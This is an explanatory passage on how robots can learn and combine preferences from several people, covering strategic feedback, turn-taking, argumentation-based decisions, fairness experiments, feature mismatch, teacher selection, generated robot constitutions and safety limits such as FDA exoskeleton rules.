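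A demonstration also reveals only a person's favourite option. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that people take turns controlling the robot, which carries out each option only the first time a given person picks it. People who prefer to have good things sooner then pick the options from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. An option earns 1 point for each first pick, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, and the robot chooses an option at random with probability proportional to its points.

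This procedure limits how much total utility the group can lose in the worst case. But half the time it ignores the points and chooses an option at random. In the example, it would pick the compromise only about 30% of the time.

### Whether answering a query costs anything

Choosing between two animations affects the person only through what the robot learns, so c is zero. A paid rater who will never encounter the robot has no motive to mislead it, but also loses nothing by being careless. The people who will live with the robot have the best claim to be asked, though they also have the strongest motive to exaggerate their preferences.

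Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study people who answer pairwise queries strategically. They assume Bradley–Terry answers and rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as in much of robotics. Here is an example adapted from one of their proofs, with speed as the first feature and clearance as the second:

| | Features | Total reward, honest answers | Total reward, first person strategic |
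|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle trip | (0.5, 0.5) | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| Fast trip | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | **0.53** |

The first person cares only about speed, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about clearance, with weights (0, 1). If the first person answers as though she disliked clearance, with weights (0.71, −0.71), the robot switches to the fast trip. Capping everyone's weights at a length of 1 doesn't prevent this, since the weights she reports are within the cap.

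She could also exaggerate by picking the slow trip more consistently than the strength of her preference warrants. With β = 1, someone whose reward for the slow trip is 0.5 higher picks it 62% of the time. If she picks it 49 times out of 50 instead, the robot infers a difference of 3.9, nearly eight times too large. It is hard to call this lying, because she names the trip she prefers in almost every answer.

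Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic person can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a feature that nobody cares about. With k people, any method that prevents all such manipulation will sometimes achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total, or a tenth for ten people.

As a compromise, they fit weights to each person's answers, take the median of each weight, and choose cautiously because the weights are still uncertain. The most anyone can gain by misreporting then shrinks as each person answers more queries. The proof assumes that the robot can achieve every combination of feature values, such as top speed with maximum clearance. In a narrow corridor it can't, which is why people there disagree. The median also ignores how much is at stake for a minority. If most people in the office put little weight on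 clearance, the median will be low however frightened the others are.

A designer could instead give the answers consequences by having the robot ask "fast or slow?" at the start of a delivery and then do what the person chose. This seems practical for waiting times and comfortable distances, but not for near-collisions. It also works only if the person who answers bears the result, and a customer who chooses "fast" from indoors faces no risk on the pavement.

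### Mediation, priority and turns

Some procedures don't require the robot to add up preferences. In their paper on robots as mediators, Civit and colleagues list nine responses to a conflict, including waiting for people to agree, following a random person, following the expert, finding an alternative, alternating, and talking to those involved. If the robot follows a random person or a fixed expert, nobody has a reason to lie. Waiting favours whoever wants the robot to do nothing. For example, if the carer wants another exercise and the patient wants none, a robot that waits has done what the patient wants.

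Talking can produce an option nobody had listed. When the user wants a soda and the nutritionist wants him to have less sugar, the robot could tell the nutritionist that he accepted water but seemed unhappy. The nutritionist might then allow a few sodas a week. The robot could also explain each person's reasons to the other, but only with permission. A patient who tells the robot that an exercise hurts may want it to tell her carer but not her daughter. Civit and colleagues propose these strategies but do not test them, and they list the effect on trust as an open question.

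Role-based priority sets in advance whose preferences come first. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that may receive a command from a second person in the middle of a task. A language model picks the response that best fits five earlier examples of what the robot's user preferred. A guest's request therefore counts only as much as the host would want. That may be acceptable for fetching drinks, but it is a poor rule for how close the robot comes to the guest. Priority could instead vary with the subject, so that the patient decides when to stop and the carer decides which exercises to offer.

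If they took turns, the robot would keep a clearance of 0.2 on his days and 0.8 on hers. She would have no reason to show 1.0, because she would then get 1.0 on her own days instead of the 0.8 she wants. If the robot gave more days to whoever seemed to care more, both would again have a reason to exaggerate.

Whether taking turns is better than a compromise depends on how quickly discomfort grows with distance from a person's favourite. At a constant 0.5, each of them is always 0.3 from their favourite. With turns, each is at their favourite half the time and 0.6 away the other half, which also averages 0.3. The compromise is better if being twice as far away is more than twice as bad. Taking turns makes more sense when the middle option is useless, such as half a film for each person, and when a bad turn is merely annoying.

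### What people sharing a robot consider fair

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested guaranteed turns in an online game of Tetris. Pairs of people played as a team, and an algorithm in the role of a robot decided who controlled the next seven pieces. It guaranteed each player at least 25, 33 or 50% of the turns and gave any remaining turns to whoever seemed likely to score more, with some allowance for uncertainty.

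The analysis covered 282 participants. Among the weaker players in each pair, those with a 33% guarantee trusted the system significantly more than those with a 25% guarantee. The researchers had expected fairer shares to lower the team's score but found no such loss, and median scores were higher with larger guarantees. This is encouraging for guaranteed turns, but both players wanted a high team score, and people who disagree about what the robot should do may be harder to satisfy.

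Later experiments used physical robots. In Claure, Candon and colleagues' *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), 40 people played a shooting game against one robot while a second robot could help either side. When the second robot helped both sides equally, participants rated its fairness at 3.48 out of 5. When it favoured one side for half of a two-minute round, the rating fell to 1.63 if the favouritism came late and 1.60 if it came early. Participants who were favoured gave slightly higher fairness ratings than those who were not (2.45 against 1.96 across all rounds), but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the rival was a robot, the study can't show how people feel when a colleague gets the extra help.

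Ratings of the robot's fairness also fell faster than they recovered. When the favouritism came early, the rating dropped from 2.88 to 1.92 by the middle of the round, and a minute of equal help raised it only to 2.22. *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026) added a study in which two people shared the helper and each tried to reach their own target score. The robot announced beforehand whether it would help them equally. People who expected equal help and didn't get it judged the robot more harshly than those who had expected favouritism.

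A deployer should therefore tell people how a shared robot will divide its time. But the same result means a company could improve its fairness ratings by promising less, so the ratings are weak evidence that an arrangement is fair. There is little evidence on more elaborate rules. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) describes an algorithm meant to balance the two aims, but only seven people tried the final version.

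### Deciding by reasons

Ratings and rewards record how people feel about an outcome but not why. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) use a method called gradual argumentation to have the robot weigh people's reasons. Their example is a robot that assesses frailty in older adults with a questionnaire and tests of balance and walking. When a test goes wrong, the carer and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it.

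The robot works through these steps:

1. It collects the reasons that each person gives, and adds its own observations, such as a loss of balance.
2. It gives each reason a base score from 0 to 1 for its initial importance. The options, "repeat" and "don't repeat", get equal base scores.
3. It links the reasons in a diagram. A reason can support or attack an option or another reason.
4. It calculates the final strength of each reason and option, starting with the reasons that nothing else affects.
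5. It chooses the stronger option. If there is a tie, it can ask for more reasons or use another rule.

For step 4, let E be the total strength of an item's supporters minus that of its attackers. Then:

strength = base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²), if E is positive

strength = base − base × E² / (1 + E²), otherwise

In one example, the carer wants to repeat failed tests because the first attempt is often inaccurate and she believes in second chances. The patient is short of time, which counts against repeating. All base scores are 0.5, so E for "repeat" is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. This gives "repeat" a strength of 0.6, against 0.4 for "don't repeat", and the robot plans to repeat failed tests. Then the patient loses her balance. This supports another reason against repeating, a possible risk of falling, and raises that reason's strength to 0.6. E for "repeat" falls to −0.1 and the option's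 strength to 0.495, so the robot decides not to repeat failed tests.

Civit and colleagues also calculated the result for every combination of reasons in their diagram, with all base scores at 0.5:

| Who wants to repeat | Fall-risk reasons in the diagram | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Patient | No | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Carer | Yes | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
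| Carer | No | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

These percentages count combinations, some of which may never occur in a clinic. Still, they show that the risk of falling usually determines whether the test is repeated, regardless of who wants to repeat it. That is probably right for frail patients, but it results from how the designers drew the diagram. They developed the reasons with healthcare professionals and care recipients, and by watching real sessions.

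Setting the base scores is also difficult. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, 2026) derives them from a person's preferences among the reasons, so nobody has to invent numbers. This helps with one person's reasons, but a 0.9 from the carer may not mean the same as a 0.9 from the patient. Civit and colleagues mention that a carer's medical reasons might deserve higher scores, but warn that this could put the carer's preferences ahead of the patient's autonomy.

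The method has so far passed mathematical checks and worked examples. The group has used robots for frailty assessments, but Civit describes user studies of the framework as future work. The robot's explanations and its ability to take in spoken objections are also future work.

### Reasons or a fixed rule

Reasons have the advantage that people can check and dispute them. A learned reward may show that the patient prefers, by 2.9 points, not to repeat a test, but nobody can correct that number by looking at the facts. If the robot's reason is that she lost her balance, she can reply that she tripped on a cable. Civit also argues that a single number hides the different values behind it.

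But argumentation also adds things up. E sums reasons where a welfare rule sums rewards, so it favours whoever can think of more reasons. Suppose the patient gives one reason, that she doesn't feel safe, which gets the maximum score of 1. The carer gives three reasons for repeating the test, each scored 0.5. If the robot has observed nothing relevant, E for "repeat" is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the robot asks her to do the test again. Her refusal should settle the decision, so a formula in which other reasons can outweigh it is the wrong tool, however transparent it is.

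People can also invent reasons or inflate their scores, and Civit and colleagues suggest a safety layer to detect this. Some false reasons are easier to catch than false preferences. For example, the carer can look into the waiting room to see whether it is full, although nobody can check "I feel unwell" in the same way.

A fixed welfare rule requires less of people. It can take into account a resident with dementia who cannot argue her case, if somebody has a reasonable estimate of how she is affected. It can protect a pedestrian who is near the robot for three seconds, and it works when the robot has no time to talk. People can also know the rule in advance, and the fairness experiments suggest that this matters to them. But errors in the estimates may go unnoticed, especially for people whose lives the designers know little about.

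Decisions about a shared exercise robot that can wait, such as next week's programme, therefore seem better based on people's reasons, provided that a member of staff hears the objections and can overrule the formula. Otherwise the carer, who works with the robot every day, will have many chances to correct it, and a patient who meets it once will have almost none. A fixed rule is more practical for moving through a crowded corridor, and the people who walk there should be able to challenge it afterwards.

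## What designers decide before anyone is asked

The designers of the frailty-assessment robot drew its diagram of reasons before any particular patient could object to repeating a test. Designers of robots that learn from queries also make choices in advance, including the features, the robot's starting beliefs, the trajectories it can show and the model of how people answer. They or the deployer also choose whom to ask, how many groups to serve and which limits no user can change. Each of these choices, even the technical ones, can determine whose preferences the robot follows.

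### Preferences the robot cannot represent

Suppose a blind colleague in the office wants to hear the robot coming. The robot measures speed and clearance but not sound, and its motor is louder at speed, so he tends to pick the fast trip. If he picks it in eight queries out of ten, a robot that started with equal probability on the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) now assigns a 98% probability to his caring more about speed than clearance. Then the company fits a quieter motor. The robot now passes him quickly, and he can barely hear it coming.

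In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain how this kind of error arises. People judge a trajectory by the aspects that matter to them, but the robot interprets their answers as if they had used its own features. When the two differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward. Bobu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to someone, so designers should expect some mismatch.

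A missing feature can also prevent the robot from learning a preference. Say another colleague has no sight in her left eye and wants the robot to pass on her right. If passes on the left and right have the same speed and clearance, they have the same reward under any weights, so the robot learns nothing when she picks the right every time. When speed and clearance vary too, she still chooses by side, so her answers look random. A robot that estimated her rationality coefficient would put it near zero, treating her firm preference as carelessness.

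Measuring everything is no solution, because a robot with too many features may learn from accidental patterns, such as the colour of the carpet. Bobu and colleagues propose a score that balances the two risks:

alignment = −(error in reconstructing the person's representation from the robot's) − λ × (number of features the robot uses)

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra feature. The formula covers one person, but designers could extend it to a whole building by adding up everyone's errors. A feature that matters to one person in a hundred would then reduce the total error only slightly, and the penalty could easily exceed that reduction. If it did, the formula would drop the feature, and that person's answers could never restore it.

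Designers can instead let a neural network learn features from sensor data. The network then needs large and varied training data, and whoever collects the data influences which features it learns. An easier precaution is to ask people in open interviews what matters to them before showing them any trajectories, which would have given the blind colleague a chance to mention the sound.

### Starting beliefs and guided attention

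A robot also needs a prior, the probabilities it gives to different weights before the first answer. Merker and colleagues use the prior to direct queries at features that the person's demonstrations neglected. Software first sorts the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant to the task. It uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find the neglected features and a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. The robot then keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, treats all weights on the neglected ones as equally plausible, and assumes that the weights on the irrelevant ones are close to zero. Choosing queries by information gain then favors questions about the neglected features, because most of the robot's remaining uncertainty is about them.

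In simulation, this prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in a kitchen scene where the simulated teacher neglected both the arm's distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. These percentages compare the true reward of the trajectories that each robot ranked highest. When the software wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot started out worse because it discarded something it had already learned.

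The "irrelevant" label has the most lasting effect. Suppose a person's true weight on a feature is 1, and each query compares two trajectories that differ by one unit in that feature alone. If the robot's prior is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, it needs about five typical answers for its best estimate to reach 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it needs about 460. The robot would probably never collect that many, because its prior leaves little uncertainty about the feature and it would ask about others instead. Merker and colleagues' language model judges relevance from a description of the task. It may reasonably label a bowl on the counter irrelevant to carrying a spoon if the description doesn't mention that the bowl holds peanuts and that someone in the household is allergic to them.

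Before the queries, the robot also names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it. Merker and colleagues' participants tried four versions of the robot, covering every combination of with or without the new prior and with or without these explanations. The prior and the explanations made each other more effective. With explanations, participants found the queries easier, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference.

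After an explanation, the robot also assumes that the person's answers ignore every feature the robot did not name. Suppose a person with weights of 2 on speed and 1 on clearance compares a fast trip, with speed 0.9 and clearance 0.2, with a slow one, with speed 0.4 and clearance 0.8. The robot asks her to focus on clearance, but she weighs both features as usual and picks the fast trip 60% of the time. If the robot takes those answers to be about clearance alone, it infers a clearance weight of −0.67 instead of her true weight of +1, and concludes that she wants it to come closer. The formula for choosing queries ignores the other features too, so it doesn't require the two trips to match on speed.

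Following the instruction perfectly doesn't fully solve the problem. The simulated people in Merker and colleagues' study did follow it perfectly, but when they had neglected only one feature, their explanations helped at first and then the learned rewards got worse. The robot caps the total size of the weights, so the other weights shrank as the weight on the named feature grew, and the answers contained nothing about how to balance them.

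An explanation like this informs people's answers if it points out something they would have wanted to consider and leaves them free to give it any weight, including none. It steers their answers if it changes how much the feature seems to matter. The office robot could truthfully say that it is unsure how much room people need, or that it is unsure how long they are willing to wait. The first draws attention to the concern of the colleague with the stick, and the second to that of the people waiting for lunch. Merker and colleagues could check the effect of their explanations against an assigned target, but people answering for themselves have no such target.

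Designers could test whether naming a feature steers people's answers by randomly assigning them to hear about clearance, speed or no feature. If the groups end up with different weights, the explanation has influenced the result. Designers could also finish with a few queries that name no feature and ask people to weigh everything together. These final answers should determine the balance between features, and answers to the earlier queries that named a feature should only fill in details.

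### What people see

The designers also decide which trajectories people can compare. Merker and colleagues showed theirs in simulation because a physical arm moving arbitrarily would be unsafe. A safety filter would have fixed that, but participants would then have seen only acceptable behaviour. The paper cites work showing that rewards calibrated on such data give too much credit to behaviour people reject. So if a company leaves alarming trips out of its queries to avoid upsetting people, they can't object to those trips. How often each remaining option appears can also reverse a pooled ranking. The blind colleague can't answer at all if every query is a pair of silent animations.

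### Choosing teachers by reliability

A robot with several possible teachers could save time by asking the most useful one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every teacher has the same reward but a different, known rationality coefficient. For each query, the algorithm calculates how much each teacher's answer should reduce the error in the learned weights on average, and picks the teacher with the largest reduction.

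A robot can often learn more from a less consistent teacher than from the most consistent one. Suppose the robot already knows that slow is better than fast, but not whether the difference in reward is 0.5 or 2. A very consistent teacher (β = 10) picks slow more than 99% of the time in either case, so the answer provides only about 0.003 bits of information. A less consistent teacher (β = 1) picks slow 62% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2, so the answer provides about 0.067 bits, roughly twenty times as much. In simulations with 21 teachers, the algorithm first asked consistent teachers, to learn which option was better, and later asked less consistent ones, to learn how much better it was.

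*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost for each teacher and lets the system decide when to stop asking and act. In the main test, a simulated system recommends conferences to a student and can spend a day consulting one of three professors, whose answers range from random to highly accurate. The system earned more and learned more accurate rewards when it could pick the professor than when it got one at random.

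Both papers assume there is one correct reward. Freedman and colleagues put differences in values outside their scope. Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work, even though they test their algorithm on restaurant recommendations, where people differ over features such as spiciness and vegan food.

In the corridor, the assumption fails when four people from the majority mildly prefer the fast trip and a fifth is frightened of it. With β = 10, each of the four picks fast 88% of the time, and the fifth almost always picks slow. If we fit one shared reward to their answers, with a separate non-negative β for each person, the best fit rates the fast trip higher and gives the frightened person a β of zero. The algorithm therefore classifies her answers as random, although she is the most consistent of the five. A system that selects teachers by how much they can contribute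 would then stop asking her.

Teacher selection can still be useful. Freedman and colleagues also apply it to a vaccine trial, where the "teachers" are COVID-19 tests of varying accuracy. The assumption holds there because a patient either is infected or isn't. Some questions about robots also have one right answer. For example, a physiotherapist is more likely than a paid rater to know whether an exercise strains the knee. But whether the strain is worth it depends on the person.

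Where tastes differ, designers could measure a person's reliability by comparing their answers with their own earlier answers instead of with other people's. The frightened colleague would then score highly, but the measure would still work against a resident who tires quickly and the woman who chooses by side when the robot doesn't measure sides. An algorithm that weighs information against cost will also ask a deaf resident less often if she needs an interpreter, because each of her answers costs more. Asking her less often is sensible when someone else could supply the same fact, but not when the robot needs to learn her own preference.

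### Who the teachers are

Participants in studies of robot preferences are often young, like Basu and colleagues' drivers and Bhat and colleagues' students. The average age in Merker and colleagues' study was 23.8. Kim and colleagues used no human participants, although they warn of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a small group of annotators sets the direction for everyone. These samples are adequate for testing whether a method works, but they become a problem when a company reuses the learned weights as a default for a nursing home.

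The mix of teachers can reverse the result without anyone changing their mind. In the office, 20% of people are frightened of the fast trip. This table shows what happens if the company recruits a different mix:

| Frightened share of teachers | Average utility, fast / slow | Fast wins, β = 1 | Fast wins, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 / 0.82 | 52% | 79% |
| 20%, as in the building | 0.80 / 0.84 | 49% | 70% |
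| 50% | 0.50 / 0.90 | 41% | 44% |

If 10% of the people sampled are frightened, even a method that measured average utility perfectly would choose the fast trip, which is wrong for the building. If 50% are, ordinary pooling chooses the slow trip even at β = 10. A company could recruit extra frightened people to make up for what pooling loses. That may well be justified, but the company would be deciding how much those people's preferences should count, and it should say so openly.

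Disagreement among teachers is also easy to miss. Freedman and colleagues note that three influential language-model projects treated all their feedback as coming from a single teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed with each other 23 to 37% of the time.

### Limits that no answer can change

Designers can also forbid some trajectories. In the crowded corridor, the fast trip has a clearance of 0.2. If the designers forbid clearances below 0.15, the robot may choose either trip, and with β = 10 the pooled answers lead it to go fast. If they set the limit at 0.25, it has to go slowly. The choice between these limits therefore determines whether the robot does what the 80% or the 20% prefer.

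Developers now write many such limits in ordinary language. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind project, call a list of these rules a constitution and give it to the AI model that controls the robot. They generate most of their constitutions automatically:

1. An AI model looks at a photo of a home or office and suggests a change that would make it risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. Another model edits the photo.
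2. The first model writes good, neutral and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones.
3. Software combines the rules into a constitution.
4. A model invents a case in which a rule would go wrong and amends the rule to cover it. It can repeat this many times.

The researchers compared 339 constitutions by how often a model using each one agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. They tested the model both normally and when told to swap good and bad. The best constitution averaged 84.3% agreement across the two tests. It raised agreement only from 83.6% to 87.7% on the normal test, but from 33.6% to 80.9% when the model was told to swap good and bad.

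People had labelled about half of the 2,273 test instructions, and the researchers settled disagreements by vote. A score of 84.3% therefore measures agreement with the labels that won. It doesn't show whether the people who were outvoted had something in common, such as a disability. Some of the test questions come from injury reports collected at about 100 US hospitals. These reports are a good source for burns and cuts, but they won't include a woman who stops using a corridor because the robot frightens her.

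Sermanet and colleagues recognise much of this. They don't recommend any constitution for universal use, and they say that the people who vote should represent those the robot will serve. Collecting labels from many places and groups was beyond the scope of their project, so they expect each organisation that deploys a robot to do it. One example is a generated rule against touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most offices but might suit a hospital. In another, the model generated an objection to cutting an egg on the grounds that the egg was a living thing. They decline to call this an error, since people disagree about it too.

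They argue that written rules are useful because people can read and change them. But their best constitution runs to almost 300,000 characters, about as long as a short novel, and few nursing-home managers will check it line by line. A constitution of about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%, two points lower. It seems worth accepting the lower score for a document that residents' families could read.

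But short rules leave more to interpretation. One generated constitution tells the robot to "avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans". If fright counts as distress, this rule protects the minority in the corridor from being outvoted. It might also stop an exercise robot from encouraging anyone who grumbles. If nobody specifies how much distress is too much, the robot's model will set the limit.

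More recent systems let whoever writes their instructions set the limits. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes training models to reason about safety constraints in their system instructions, the text a model receives before it starts work. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's latest reasoning model for robots is better at detecting people and can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. That protects most pedestrians, but a robot that stops on a narrow pavement may block a wheelchair user who can't step off the kerb. For the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research without a guaranteed safety rating, and makes anyone who tests the models responsible for using them safely.

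### Standards and device rules

Factories have had detailed safety standards for years, including ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. But the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) finds few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks specific to humanoids or service robots, and little agreement on how much risk is acceptable in public places or homes.

Medical devices are an exception. *Classification of the Powered Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2015) set requirements for motorised frames that help people with weak or paralysed legs to walk. Patients need a prescription. Manufacturers must check the software and run clinical tests that account for how much supervision the user needs and where the device will operate, including obstacles and terrain. They must also provide training for the clinician, the user and a companion, and state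 for which patients the evidence shows that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

US law automatically puts new types of device in class III, which requires the strictest form of approval. In 2013, Argo Medical Technologies asked the FDA to classify its ReWalk exoskeleton and recommended the less demanding class II. The FDA reviewed the evidence and agreed a year later, and its product database still lists these devices in class II. The manufacturer therefore took part in deciding how strictly to regulate its own product, which is more influence than a patient gets by answering queries, though this doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

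The rule mostly governs evidence and doesn't specify how fast a patient should walk or how much effort she should make. But the cost of testing pushes companies to serve fewer groups of users, so a patient with an unusual gait may lose her preferred setting even though no rule forbids it.

### Whose values the limits contain

The best reason to let experts or the law set limits is that queries are poor at revealing rare dangers. If an exercise causes an injury once in every 1,000 sessions, a resident who has done 20 sessions has only a 2% chance of having been hurt. She can say accurately whether she enjoys the exercise, but clinical tests are a much better guide to its risk. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that designers must build safety in from the start because no training process will cover every situation a robot may meet. Limits also protect people who never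 answered a query, and users cannot remove these limits by exaggerating their preferences.

Critics can reply that "safe" contains a value judgement. Experts can estimate how many falls a speed limit would prevent, but not how much avoiding a fall matters to the patient. Like the nursing home, they also have a reason to be too cautious. In addition, only a few people write the limits. In the examples above, they include a manufacturer, a regulator and a research group whose AI model drafted the rules.

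This argument supports widening the group that sets the limits, but it only weakly supports having no limits. Without a minimum clearance, the frightened colleague's protection depends on the features, the recruitment and the answer model, which the same few people chose and which are harder for her to see. She can at least read a published limit of 0.25, ask for the reasons and campaign for 0.4. If companies had to report incidents in a standard form, as *Safety in Embodied AI* recommends, they would also learn which limits are wrong, provided the form covered people who were frightened or blocked as well as people who were hurt.

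Who may change a safety limit should also depend on who bears the risk. Anyone should be able to make a limit stricter for themselves, such as by asking the robot to keep further away. Loosening a limit is reasonable when the person asking understands the danger and would be the only one harmed. An exoskeleton user might accept a higher chance of falling to walk on grass, and an expert who forbids it needs a better reason than concern for her. A delivery customer does not have the same claim to let a robot pass closer to pedestrians, because the pedestrians could be hurt.

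A robot doesn't have to refuse every request that exceeds a limit, either. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise safety tests that only check whether a robot follows rules or makes the right yes-or-no judgement. Their benchmark has 1,632 tasks and six possible responses: carrying out the request, refusing, asking for clarification, carrying it out with restrictions, recovering from a problem on its own, and calling a person. If a patient asks for a longer session than the limit allows, the robot could offer gentler exercises for the extra time or call someone who can approve an exception. The designers would still have to choose whom it calls, and her physiotherapist, her daughter and the night nurse might give different answers.
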